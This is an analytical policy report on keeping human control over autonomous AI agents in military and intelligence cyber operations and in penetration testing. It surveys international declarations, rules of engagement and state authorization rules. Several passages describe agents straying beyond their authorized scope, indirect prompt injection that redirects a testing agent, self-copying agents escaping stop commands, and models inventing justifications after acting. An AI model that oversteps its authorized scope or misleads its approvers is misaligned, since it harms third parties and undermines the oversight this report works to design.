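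Cyber operations need more human control than missile strikes because operators know less about their targets beforehand. A missile crew can often study a target before launch, but an intruder learns much of what is in a network only by entering it. The person who approves the operation at the start therefore lacks information that is important under all of the tests. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for targets mapped in advance would seldom apply, because an agent that decides to enter a machine it found during the intrusion is pursuing a target that appeared after launch.

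Shared civilian infrastructure makes the problem worse. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers is a military target only while it does so, and may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. Much of what armed forces use in cyberspace is like the bus, including rented servers, commercial software and cables that carry everybody's traffic. Applying the ICRC's restriction to networks would probably rule out most of the targets an autonomous agent might attack.

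### Whether the standard should carry over

Supporters of applying the standard to cyber agents can base their case on these last two differences. The law of armed conflict requires a judgement about harm to civilians, whatever the means of attack. If the operator knows less about the target and civilians share more of it, that judgement becomes harder and the need for a person grows. Software cannot be held responsible for a mistake in either domain, and asking a person often takes only a few minutes.

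Opponents can reply that the standard does not fit most cyber operations, because it requires control over each attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, defines a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Spying does neither, and most of it happens in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. A rule about attacks would require no control over an agent that reads a ministry's email for a year. If every connection counted as an attack, the same rule would require thousands of approvals an hour, and people would grant them without review.

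This reply is convincing about the unit of control, but it doesn't address the reasons for wanting control. For those same reasons, an operator can require human control over something other than an attack, such as entering a system with a new owner or making a change the operator cannot undo.

That leads to the middle position, that the level of control should depend on context. It suits network agents well, because the level can change from one step of an intrusion to the next. Its weakness is that it relies on exceptions, which Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted states to agree on internationally. The Geneva talks have produced no binding exceptions for missiles, let alone malware. Until states agree, operators will write their own exceptions, and they have an obvious interest in making them generous. This is still the most usable of the positions, provided someone outside the operation approves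 the exceptions before it starts.

### One test applied to one operation

Suppose two states are at war, and one sends an agent into the other's military fuel-supply network. The commander has approved only one effect, making the delivery database unavailable for two days. The agent gets in through a depot clerk's laptop and passes through four more machines, one of them owned by a private haulage company. It then finds that the database runs on a rented server that also hosts the dispatch system of a regional ambulance service.

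If the agent shuts down the whole server without asking, the operation clearly fails Roff and Moyes's test, even with a signed order, because the commander misunderstood the target when approving the operation and nobody judged the attack that actually took place. If the agent stops instead, and an officer confirms from a separate source that the two systems share a server and then has only the fuel database locked, the operation meets the test's conditions on information and timely judgement.

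It is less clear how the test applies to the haulage company's machine. If entering it was an attack, someone should have judged that attack separately. If it was not an attack, because nothing broke, the test does not apply, even though a civilian company now has a foreign army's software on its computer. The test also sets no threshold for how predictable the agent must be. A model may have stayed within its authorized targets in a hundred rehearsals, but those rehearsals may not have included a server shared with an ambulance service.

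The hardest version is when the agent stops to ask for approval. It reports that the ambulance service has a backup dispatch system and recommends shutting down the server. The officer has ten minutes to decide, finds the report plausible and approves. A person has made a timely decision and is accountable for it, but their information was accurate only if the backup exists, and the agent's report is the sole evidence that it does.

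## What states have promised on military AI and whether it covers cyber operations

The Geneva talks deal only with weapons, but states have also made broader promises about military AI. The main ones are a US-led declaration, the outcome documents of three summits, and several UN General Assembly resolutions. None is legally binding. They contain useful commitments on testing and training, but very little about which actions a person must approve.

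### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The US government presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and 32 states had endorsed it by the start of November. Its core is a list of ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) discuss them individually in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both worked for the Pentagon, and Steene helped develop the declaration. The last column applies each measure to a cyber agent.

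| Measure | What states should do | What this would mean for a cyber agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their military organizations adopt the principles | A cyber command writes them into its procedures |
| B | Take steps such as legal reviews | Lawyers check the agent before its first use |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | A senior official approves building and fielding an agent that could cut off electricity |
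| D | Minimize unintended bias | Developers check that the agent does not treat a computer as hostile because of its language settings |
| E | Ensure that staff take appropriate care | Operators confirm who owns a machine before the agent enters it |
| F | Let defence staff audit methods, data sources and documentation | Auditors can examine how developers built the agent and its model |
| G | Train the people who use or approve a system | The approving officer learns how often the agent's reports are wrong |
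| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | "Copy email from this ministry's server" qualifies, but "break into networks" does not |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | Testers check that the agent stays within its targets, and repeat the check when the model changes |
| J | Have safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system | Operators can stop every running copy |

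Steene and Jenks point out that measure C covers development and deployment but not use. Once senior officials had approved an agent for service, a junior officer could choose its targets without asking them again, and the state would still be following the measure. Steene and Jenks find the limits on use in measures B, E and G, which concern law, care and training, but none of the ten measures requires a person to approve a target.

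Measure H would probably change the most in practice. A language model can attempt almost anything a hacker can, so the only way a military could define its use would be through the tools and limits in the scaffold. It might keep one general model and prepare a separate configuration for each kind of mission. That would also make measure I easier to meet, because testers would know what the agent was supposed to do. Most published tests measure whether an agent can break into a system, but a military following measure I would also need to know whether the agent stays within its target. OpenAI found that two of its own models differed greatly in this respect.

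Measure F is hard to meet for armed forces that use commercial models. In May 2026 the US defence department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A company may well show a military customer its test results, but it has commercial reasons to keep its training data to itself. Outsiders would learn nothing even if a state complied fully, because, as Steene and Jenks explain, the measure gives only a state's own defence establishment a right to inspect anything.

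Measure J has the widest reach. Steene and Jenks apply it to all military AI, including systems that play no part in an attack, so it would cover an agent that only reads email. But the measure lists deactivation only as an example of a suitable safeguard, so a state could choose a different one.

### Cyber commands and intelligence agencies

The Declaration's definition of AI includes applications that "perform tasks that remain purely in the digital realm", although the word "cyber" does not appear in the document. The Declaration describes autonomy as operating without further human intervention after activation. According to a US fact sheet quoted by Steene and Jenks, the norms apply across military domains, whatever a system's function. On any ordinary reading, this covers an intrusion agent run by a country's armed forces. The United States has therefore endorsed principles for military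 cyber agents, although its own Directive 3000.09 exempts them.

It is less clear whether the Declaration covers intelligence agencies. Its measures are addressed to "military organizations", and Steene and Jenks include systems that collect and combine intelligence data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) arguably counts as a military organization because it is part of the defence department, but the Central Intelligence Agency is not part of that department. If both agencies sent the same cyber agent into the same foreign ministry's networks, the Declaration might apply only to the NSA's operation.

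### The Declaration under the Trump administration

Support grew quickly at first. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports 47 endorsing states by late November 2023, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) reports 54 by March 2024. The State Department hosted participants from 60 countries that month, and the endorsing states planned three working groups.

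The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the Declaration or reaffirmed it. The US government used to promote the Declaration but seems to have stopped. In their 2025 *Explanation of vote* at the UN, US diplomats rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" but welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. The Declaration would fit that policy because it is not a UN agreement. But the administration also refused to endorse the outcome of the 2026 summit in Spain, which was not a UN meeting either. By June 2026, the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on any AI framework, though it was still talking to allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

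### The three REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Companies, researchers and campaign groups take part alongside governments.

| Outcome | Wording on people's role | Mention of cyber operations | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | None | 57 | Yes | Yes |
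| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained" | One of five uses that may deserve special attention | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | The "nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate" | None, though cyber threats to AI systems appear | 45 | No | No |

The endorsement figures for The Hague come from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, those for Seoul from South Korea's Foreign Ministry, and those for the last summit from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

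The Hague text, REAIM (2023), also calls for human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This qualification is sensible, because a person may have ten minutes to judge several hours of an agent's work, but the text does not specify how to address these limitations.

Of the three texts, the Seoul one, REAIM (2024), is the most demanding on human control. In it, states agreed that human involvement should include measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". It is also the only one to name "AI in cyber operations" as a possible high-impact use. But copying a ministry's files is not a use of force in the usual legal sense, so for most intrusions only the vaguer requirement of appropriate involvement would apply.

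REAIM (2026), negotiated in A Coruña, concentrates on procedure. It recommends updating risk assessments as systems change, keeping audit trails, reporting incidents, and setting clear chains of command. A cyber unit could adopt all of these measures now. The text also says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, but this covers only tools that advise a commander, not agents that enter a network and act there. For such agents, the state has to judge what degree of human involvement is appropriate, considering factors such as the operator's training and fatigue.

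The A Coruña text also had much less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, and ten more had joined by the time Spain published its list of 45. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, called the text the first REAIM outcome endorsed by neither the United States nor China, and expressed doubt that there would be another summit.

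### The General Assembly's resolutions

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI. A year later it voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

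Both resolutions mainly organized discussion. In his report after the first, the secretary-general raised the loss of human control as a core concern and urged nuclear-armed states to agree that people, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Of the submissions he received, 31 came from states, compared with 73 for a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject of military AI.

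The UN General Assembly used firmer language in a separate resolution of December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), calling for states to ensure that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications. A committee of the Assembly had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States voted against it, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The resolution concerns AI that states build into these nuclear systems, which is a different danger from an agent that breaks into a rival's nuclear command network.

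Cyber operations were on the programme of the June 2026 Geneva talks, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). The participants did not agree on any rules. The United States did not attend, and Russia's representative opposed all binding measures, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Most participants wanted further talks and left the next step to the UN General Assembly.

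### Spies, contractors and self-copying software

Peacetime espionage is the largest gap. The Declaration applies outside war, so an air force that uses an AI agent to spy on a foreign ministry should at least test it and be able to turn it off. But none of these texts restricts the spying itself, and a civilian intelligence service can run the same operation without following any of the ten measures. Even if China had endorsed every text, it could have answered the accusation over GTG-1002 by saying the group was not part of its armed forces.

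The Declaration leaves a similar gap for contractors because it does not mention contracts, although a conscientious government could write all ten measures into one. Joris and colleagues complain that the official sessions in Geneva paid little attention to companies, even though companies supply the models, the computing infrastructure and much of the expertise. The Declaration is even further from covering criminal groups that a government merely tolerates. The relevant promise for those groups is the UN norm against knowingly letting others use a state's territory.

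AI suppliers sometimes set their own limits on how governments use their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the US defence department not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance, which led to a dispute. Such limits can matter a good deal, but a government with eight suppliers can usually find one with looser limits.

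None of these texts contains a rule on self-propagation. An army could, for example, build a program that copies itself through an enemy railway's network to find the timetables of military trains. If lawyers reviewed the program, testers ran it on a simulated railway, a general approved it, and operators could send a command to stop it, the army would formally have met the Declaration's measures. The program could still copy itself through a shared server into a customs agency, onto a machine that cannot receive the stop command. Measure J comes closest to providing a safeguard against this, but the army would learn that its stop command was inadequate only after the copy was out of reach.

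### Pledges that would fill the gaps

In the simplest pledge, a state would promise not to use autonomous agents against hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems. This would close the loophole that the word "intentionally" leaves in the UN norms, provided that the pledge covered every entry into these systems by an agent the state had launched, including unintended entries.

The three kinds of target need different wording. Armed forces have no good reason to want an exception for hospitals, so a complete ban on attacking them is realistic. A ban is harder to agree on for power grids because military bases often draw electricity from them, and a state at war will want to keep the option of attacking. It might still promise that a person would approve each harmful step. More states could probably accept this than a ban, because they would be giving up much less.

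The ban should also cover spying on nuclear command systems. Access that allows spying usually allows sabotage too, so a government that discovers an agent in these systems may fear that an enemy is about to disable its ability to retaliate. It would have to decide how to respond before it knew the agent's purpose.

An agent would need a practical way to recognize protected targets. A useful pledge would cover hospitals and also suppliers whose failure stops treatment, such as the London blood-testing provider. States could publish lists of these suppliers, but they could hardly list their nuclear networks, since that would show attackers where to find them. An agent that found signs it had entered a nuclear network would therefore have to stop and ask a human.

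Two additions would deal with the other gaps. States could apply their pledges to every agent that acts on their behalf, whether a soldier, a spy or a contractor runs it. They could also promise that no agent will copy itself outside networks that a person has named, and that every copy will expire on a fixed date. An expiry date works even when a copy has lost contact with its operators.

A state might also promise to warn others when it loses control of an agent. The A Coruña text already suggests crisis-communication arrangements for military AI, which governments could use to send these warnings. Most would be reluctant to do so because it would amount to admitting the operation, but passing the warning through a neutral country would make it a little easier.

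American diplomats would be more likely to discuss a pledge on cyber agents in the Global Mechanism, the UN's new forum on cybersecurity, than in talks on military AI that they do not attend. The United States rejected the resolution on military AI, but in the same statement it joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution and acknowledged the Global Mechanism's importance. Its support is grudging, since it also complained at length about the forum's costs and vocabulary.

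### If rivals do not reciprocate

The usual objection is that a state that keeps its promise gives an advantage to a rival that does not. A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives this as one reason both countries stayed out of the A Coruña text. He argues that military AI is secret, so states cannot easily check one another's conduct, and each fears that others will "free-ride" on its restraint. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept it.

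But some restraint is in a state's own interest, whatever its rivals promise. Let *g* be what a state gains by skipping an approval, *p* the chance that the approval would have prevented a serious mistake, and *L* the loss that mistake would cause the state. Skipping the approval makes sense only if *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. If one approval in 200 prevents such a mistake, the time saved has to be worth more than 1/200 of the loss. No agreement obliged the operators of GTG-1002 to keep their approval points, so they presumably reasoned in a similar way.

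This reply is convincing for nuclear command systems, where *L* could be a nuclear war. It is fairly convincing for self-propagation, because software that spreads freely may also infect the sender's own companies. It is weaker when speed decides the outcome. If a rival's agents can destroy data within seconds, waiting for a person is a greater disadvantage, so *g* depends on the rival after all. More reliable agents also reduce *p*.

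The reply fails most clearly for hospitals. If an agent shuts down a foreign hospital, the patients suffer most of the loss, and the state that sent the agent may bear very little of it, especially if nobody can prove which state that was. A government that considers only its own interests may therefore see little reason to spare the hospital. Either it accepts the restraint on moral and legal grounds, or it needs some assurance that other states will spare its own hospitals.

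In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the US Senate that he wanted arms control agreements to be verifiable and enforceable. A promise that a person will approve each step of a cyber operation meets neither condition, because the victim sees the same intrusion whether or not anyone approved it, and the evidence of approval is in the attacker's own logs. A promise not to attack hospitals is easier to check because the outage is usually public, even if governments disagree about who caused it.

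## How penetration testers set scope and rules of engagement for AI agents

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system pays or permits someone to attack it to find weaknesses. Commercial testers already do this under written limits, and the owner can check afterwards whether they kept to them. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that testers often launch real attacks on real systems, and that even experienced testers cannot rule out damage (Scarfone, Souppaya et al., 2008).

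A penetration tester may type the same commands as a criminal but has the owner's permission, which matters because computer-crime laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act punish access without authorization. Putting the permission in writing means nobody has to reconstruct what was allowed after a server crashes. The permission must also come from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers who had entered a county courthouse at night with a letter from the state's court administration. The sheriff argued that the state had no right to authorize a break-in at a county building, and the charges were dropped more than four months later.

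### From the authorization letter to the evidence

*Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the practitioner-written Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), calls the authorization letter a "Permission to Test". The client signs it before testing begins. It sets out the scope, acknowledges that testing can make systems unstable and frees the tester from liability for crashes. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that testers also carry a one- or two-page version to show to staff who challenge them. On liability, they differ from PTES and would ask outside testers to accept some of the risk. Liability becomes a more pressing question when testers use an AI agent, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wants contracts and insurance policies to cover the AI's autonomous actions explicitly.

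The scope list comes next. PTES requires explicit address ranges for legal reasons, though it acknowledges why some clients would rather give only the company's name and let the testers find the rest, as an attacker would. It also tells testers to confirm that the client owns each target, because otherwise they may break into a machine and learn later that it belongs to a hospital or a government agency. A client cannot consent on behalf of its cloud provider or web host, so testers need separate permission from each. If the tester is an AI agent, a scope that gives only the company's name lets the software choose the targets.

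The exclusions name systems that testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client cannot be without for a day. The permitted methods should be just as specific. If testers may crack passwords, Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to say how they will obtain them. They also want any ban, such as one on changing files, to leave "no room for interpretation". PTES has clients decide in advance what testers should do after breaking into a machine, including whether to seek full administrator rights, so that nobody has to make that decision under pressure.

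Many clients restrict testing to evenings or weekends, when an outage would do less harm. Testers also tell the client which addresses they will attack from, so its staff can distinguish the test from a real intrusion. For emergencies, PTES recommends two technical contacts at the client and two at each target organization, each reachable in two ways at any hour.

Stop conditions require testers to pause at least when the test harms the network or when they discover a real intruder, though in many cases they only have to pause work on the affected systems. The rules should specify who can let testing resume. Any departure from the plan needs permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the plan or whoever is in command.

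Evidence needs its own rules because a successful tester ends up holding a list of ways into the client's network. Testers encrypt their records and delete them when the client's policy requires it. PTES adds that testers should not open or download some kinds of data, such as health records. A screenshot of a database's structure and file permissions is enough to prove that they could have accessed the data.

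### Bug bounties and good-faith research

A bug bounty replaces the individual contract with a standing public offer. A company lists the systems that anyone may test, the methods it forbids and the rewards it pays. Many companies add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research includes taking care to avoid harm.

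These policies give limited protection to testers who never negotiated a contract. A company's safe harbour cannot cover its suppliers, and the Justice Department's policy does not prevent a private lawsuit or a prosecution abroad. Nobody at the company checks the tester's preparations beforehand, so the agent's operator has to turn each programme's rules into working limits without help. An operator who releases an agent without any limits would struggle to show that they took care.

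Agents have also strained bug bounty programmes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) gives the example of cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices. The share of security reports that proved valid fell from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025, while AI-generated submissions pushed the total to a record. The project stopped paying rewards in early 2026. The reports have since improved so much that cURL's founder now spends hours a day on good ones.

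Bounty terms may therefore need to require a person to confirm each finding before submitting it. Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, recommends dividing the work between agents and people this way for testing in general, although he runs Synack, which sells testing done this way.

### What changes when the tester is an agent

Agents are less predictable than scripted tools. Happe and colleagues argue that they also remove two other limits, because nobody can say in advance how far their effects will reach and people without a tester's training can operate them. That training includes professional ethics as well as technique. An experienced tester who finds a server with another company's name on it will usually stop and ask, even if the rules don't mention it, but the rules for an agent have to spell out much more.

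Happe and colleagues hold that users who delegate work to an agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions. They think it would be hard to blame a toolmaker who built in good safeguards if somebody later replaced the model with a stronger one that bypassed them in a way nobody could have anticipated. An operator who replaced the model without repeating the tests would be easier to blame. Model providers can also upgrade a model without the operator doing anything, so the contract should fix the version or require notice of a change.

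### Instructed limits and enforced limits

An operator can state the scope in the prompt. The model then reads the list of permitted addresses with the rest of its context and judges at each step whether it is complying. It may misjudge who owns a machine. A web page under test may also contain hidden text telling the agent to attack a different site, which is called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's tests showed that models differ greatly in how well they stay within their target when a task is hard.

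An enforced limit holds regardless of the model's reasoning. A filter blocks traffic from the agent's machine to any destination not on the scope list, a separate program checks commands before they run, and the operator gives the agent only the accounts it needs. *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents*, from the testing firm Sprocket Security, calls such measures structural controls and places them "outside the model's decision loop". CodeWall, another operator, says in its *Guardrails* documentation that its agent validates every action against the scope and will not follow a chain of exploits that leads out of it. Customers should ask where that validation runs, because a check made by the model itself is no more enforced than an instruction.

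Enforcement is the better basis for a scope, but it has gaps. The biggest appears once the agent controls a machine inside the client's network. The agent can then use that machine to connect to out-of-scope systems, while the only traffic passing through the filter goes to a permitted address. Closing this gap takes a second barrier inside the network, usually a firewall that the client controls. Address lists can also go out of date or be too coarse, since a cloud provider may give an address to another customer overnight or serve several customers from the same one.

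OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), from a non-profit foundation for software security, covers most questions of scope and rules of engagement. It requires a scope check before each action and a list of permitted actions enforced outside the model. The project's overview, OWASP's *APTS*, divides the 173 requirements into three cumulative tiers. The basic tier includes the scope check, a kill switch and tamper-evident logs. Limits on movement through a network, rules for handling credentials and regular renewal of the scope are not required until the middle tier. A platform could therefore meet all 72 basic requirements and still lack the controls that matter most once an agent is inside a network, so a hospital buying a test should check which tier the platform meets.

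The standard is at version 0.1.0. No body certifies compliance, but vendors may assess themselves. The security vendor Astra points out that customers can cite individual requirements in contracts, which at least gives them something to enforce if a vendor's claim proves false.

### Approvals and logs

OWASP's basic tier requires a human decision before any irreversible action and whenever the agent is unsure whether a system is in scope. It also requires a safe default when nobody answers in time, which in practice should be to treat the request as denied.

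Happe and colleagues want people to oversee agents everywhere outside contained test environments. They say this oversight helps well-meaning operators avoid accidents but doesn't stop malicious ones, who will approve everything. They also cite research suggesting that people tend to defer to an AI's judgement, so even a conscientious operator may approve something destructive.

Approval also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. A hospital can let the testing firm's operator decide whether an exploit is too risky for an old server, but not whether to enter a supplier's computer, because the hospital has no right to make that decision itself. OWASP asks for a written record of who may approve what, and testers should settle this before the agent starts.

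For human testers, Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging the time, tool, command and source address of every test. An agent's log should also include the model version, the instructions it received and each approval. It should record what the agent's tools did, because the model's stated reasons are weaker evidence. Happe and colleagues note that a language model may invent a justification after acting. The log should be stored where the agent cannot alter it, a requirement OWASP also puts in its middle tier.

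A clean log shows that an agent stayed within scope, but not that it tested the systems well. The Cloud Security Alliance sets a separate standard for the reliability of the results.

### Rules for a hospital's billing network

Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test its billing network with an agent. A short set of rules might look like this.

| Subject | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The hospital's head of security and the firm's team leader sign. A named operator is on duty whenever the agent runs | The agent cannot start without the operator's login |
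| Targets | Twelve billing servers and 40 office computers, listed by address | A filter drops the agent's connections to anything else |
| Exclusions | Patient records, card terminals and the systems of the company that processes insurance claims | The hospital's firewall cuts the billing network off from them during test hours |
| Methods | The agent may scan, exploit flaws and seek administrator rights on listed machines. It may not alter billing data or copy itself | A program outside the model checks each command. The hospital makes a backup first |
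| Approval | The operator approves any step that could interrupt a service. No answer within 15 minutes means no | The agent's tools wait for the operator |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. for two weeks | The agent's access switches off at 5 a.m. and expires on the last day |
| Contacts | Two technicians and a director at the hospital, and the claims company's security desk | The operator calls every number before the first night |
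| Stop | A server fails, a real intruder appears, or the agent finds a way into an unlisted system | Monitoring halts the agent after a failure. The operator handles the rest |
| Evidence | File names and permissions only, no bills or diagnoses | Logs go to a server the agent cannot reach. The firm deletes its data after 30 days |

On the third night, the agent gains administrator rights on a billing server and finds a saved password for an account at the claims company. The filter and the firewall both block the company's address. The agent records where the password is stored, without copying it, and stops work on that server while the rest of the test continues.

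The operator phones the hospital's technician, who says to go ahead because the hospital has a contract with the claims company. The operator has to refuse, because a contract to process claims does not permit anyone to break in, and the technician cannot consent for another business. The hospital tells the claims company about the password, and they replace it. If the claims company wants to know how far an intruder could have gone, its own head of security can sign an amended scope, and the testing firm's staff then update the filter.

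Because of this caution, nobody finds out whether the password works, though a real attacker would have tried it within seconds. The hospital still learns most of what it needs, since a saved password on a vulnerable server is worth fixing either way.

In a worse case, one of the twelve listed servers might stand in the hospital's building but belong to the claims company, which maintains it remotely, without the hospital or the testers noticing. The agent would then break into the claims company's server even though every technical limit worked as designed, because the list itself was wrong. AI developers have also had to deal with models under evaluation intruding into other companies' systems.

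When the operator discovers the mistake, the agent must stop at once. It must not delete its files, because that would be another unauthorized action and could destroy evidence that the owner needs. The operator preserves the log and calls the claims company that night, and the company decides what happens to the files and to any data the agent collected. Before the test resumes, someone should check who owns the other eleven servers.

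### How far the precedent reaches

Civilian scoping works because the owner consents, everyone knows who the owner is, and both sides want the systems to keep working during the test. A state operation against an adversary has none of these advantages, which affects more than its legal position.

The claims company could refuse, but in a state operation everyone with the power to refuse works for the attacker. The testing firm could also phone the company to ask who owned a server, whereas a state that asked would reveal its operation. The hospital helped throughout the test. It knew which machines were fragile, made a backup and answered the phone at two in the morning. A foreign ministry won't help its attacker, and its staff may plant decoys to mislead the agent.

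Technical enforcement is also weaker without the target's help. A state can filter the traffic leaving its own machines, but it cannot ask the target to set up the firewall that would stop an agent from moving through a captured machine to a supplier's. The state would have to rely more on the program that checks each command, and that program may have only the agent's own findings to use in determining who owns the next machine.

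Civilian testers also come across outsiders who never agreed to be tested, and their rule is to stop. That is the most useful rule to borrow from them. A testing firm loses little by following it, because it can report the route and still be paid. But for a spy, getting in through a supplier may be the whole point of the operation, so there will be constant pressure to write exceptions.

Many other practices carry over because they depend only on the operator. A state can write down its targets and exclusions, enforce them outside the model, and set an expiry date. It can keep logs that the agent cannot change, and repeat its tests whenever the model changes. Its agent can leave health records unopened and stop when ownership is unknown, even when there is nobody to ask.

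The owner's consent has no such equivalent. The closest substitute is approval from an official who did not plan the operation, will not get credit if it succeeds, and has the authority to refuse on behalf of parties such as the claims company, which will never know about the request.

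## Deciding who may authorize a state operation

Most governments that run offensive cyber operations have rules about who may approve them, but officials wrote the rules with teams of human operators in mind.

Approvals can differ greatly in how much activity they cover. Standing authority lets an official or commander run a class of operations, such as disrupting the servers of a named ransomware group, for months without asking again. Operation approval covers one plan, with its target, methods and dates. Action approval covers a single step, such as deleting a database, and comes while the operation is running. The boundary between operation approval and action approval matters more with an agent than with a human team, because an agent is less likely to stop and ask about something unexpected.

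### The American rules since 2012

President Obama signed *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, a top-secret directive on cyber operations, in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. It left most existing rules for spying unchanged. But any operation, spying included, needed the president's specific approval if it was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy, or a serious economic impact on the country.

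For operations meant to disrupt or damage, the agency also had to consult the State Department and the intelligence station chief in each country where it expected an effect. It normally needed those countries' consent too, though the directive allowed exceptions for self-defence and for military action that the president had approved. Disagreements went to committees of senior officials. In an emergency the defence secretary could act without waiting for the president, but only with limited, nonlethal measures that were unlikely to have significant consequences.

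The weak point was that the head of the agency proposing an operation judged whether it was likely to have significant consequences, and therefore whether the president had to approve it. This judgment is harder for an autonomous agent than for a human team, because the agency head must predict what the software will do if the network doesn't match the plan, as well as the effects of the plan itself. An agency head can hardly predict the software's behavior without test results.

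In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is still classified. According to CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*, the Pentagon's general counsel said the memorandum allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for "time-sensitive military operations". The secretary therefore received standing authority for operations that had previously gone to the White House one at a time. MeriTalk reports that Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum. After reading it, Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

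The Biden administration reopened the question in 2022. Officials agreed to give the State Department more say over whether to warn a third country, for example when the Pentagon wants to disable a Russian server in a state uninvolved in the dispute. Biden had not yet signed the agreement when CyberScoop reported on it. The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 as part of its cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*.

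### Ministers and judges in Britain

Britain's National Cyber Force, formed in 2020, combines staff from the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence services, chiefly the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Its 2023 paper *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* describes a system of ministerial approval, judicial oversight and parliamentary scrutiny.

Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state authorize GCHQ to do things abroad that would otherwise break British law. The authorization lasts up to six months unless renewed. It can cover one act or one operation, or it can work as a standing authority for any act of a described kind.

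GCHQ generally needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to hack a computer for information if the case has a sufficient link to Britain, and a judicial commissioner must approve the minister's decision to issue it. A section 7 authorization doesn't need a judge's approval beforehand, though the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews its use later. A judge may therefore scrutinize the copying of one person's files more closely than the disruption of a foreign server, because the 2016 act is mainly about privacy.

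Suppose a minister authorizes disrupting "servers used by" a ransomware group. A human team would work out which servers those are and argue about the doubtful ones. An agent given the same authorization would in practice decide this itself, unless a person had to confirm each server.

### The case for leaving it to commanders

Officers and their supporters want commanders to hold the authority because a target may repair the flaw that gives access, or notice the intruder, while officials in the capital are still meeting. Consulting more departments may also make leaks more likely. John Bolton, who was national security adviser when NSPM-13 took effect, wrote that the earlier process among departments was "frozen solid". Gary Corn, a former general counsel of US Cyber Command, told CyberScoop that requiring case-by-case decisions by the National Security Council would undermine the point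 of delegating. He added that the Pentagon reviews every proposed operation for compliance with the law.

Michael Daniel, the cybersecurity coordinator in Obama's White House, would give broader and more senior review to operations that carry more diplomatic risk, have more destructive effects, or are more likely to set a precedent that other states will copy.

A standing authority with a limit on effects would give both Corn and Daniel most of what they want, since Corn objects to going back to the White House every time and Daniel wants senior review mainly for serious cases. Neither argument supports leaving the decision to software. The delays that Corn wants to avoid come from consulting other departments, whereas a commander who already holds the authority can answer an agent's request within minutes.

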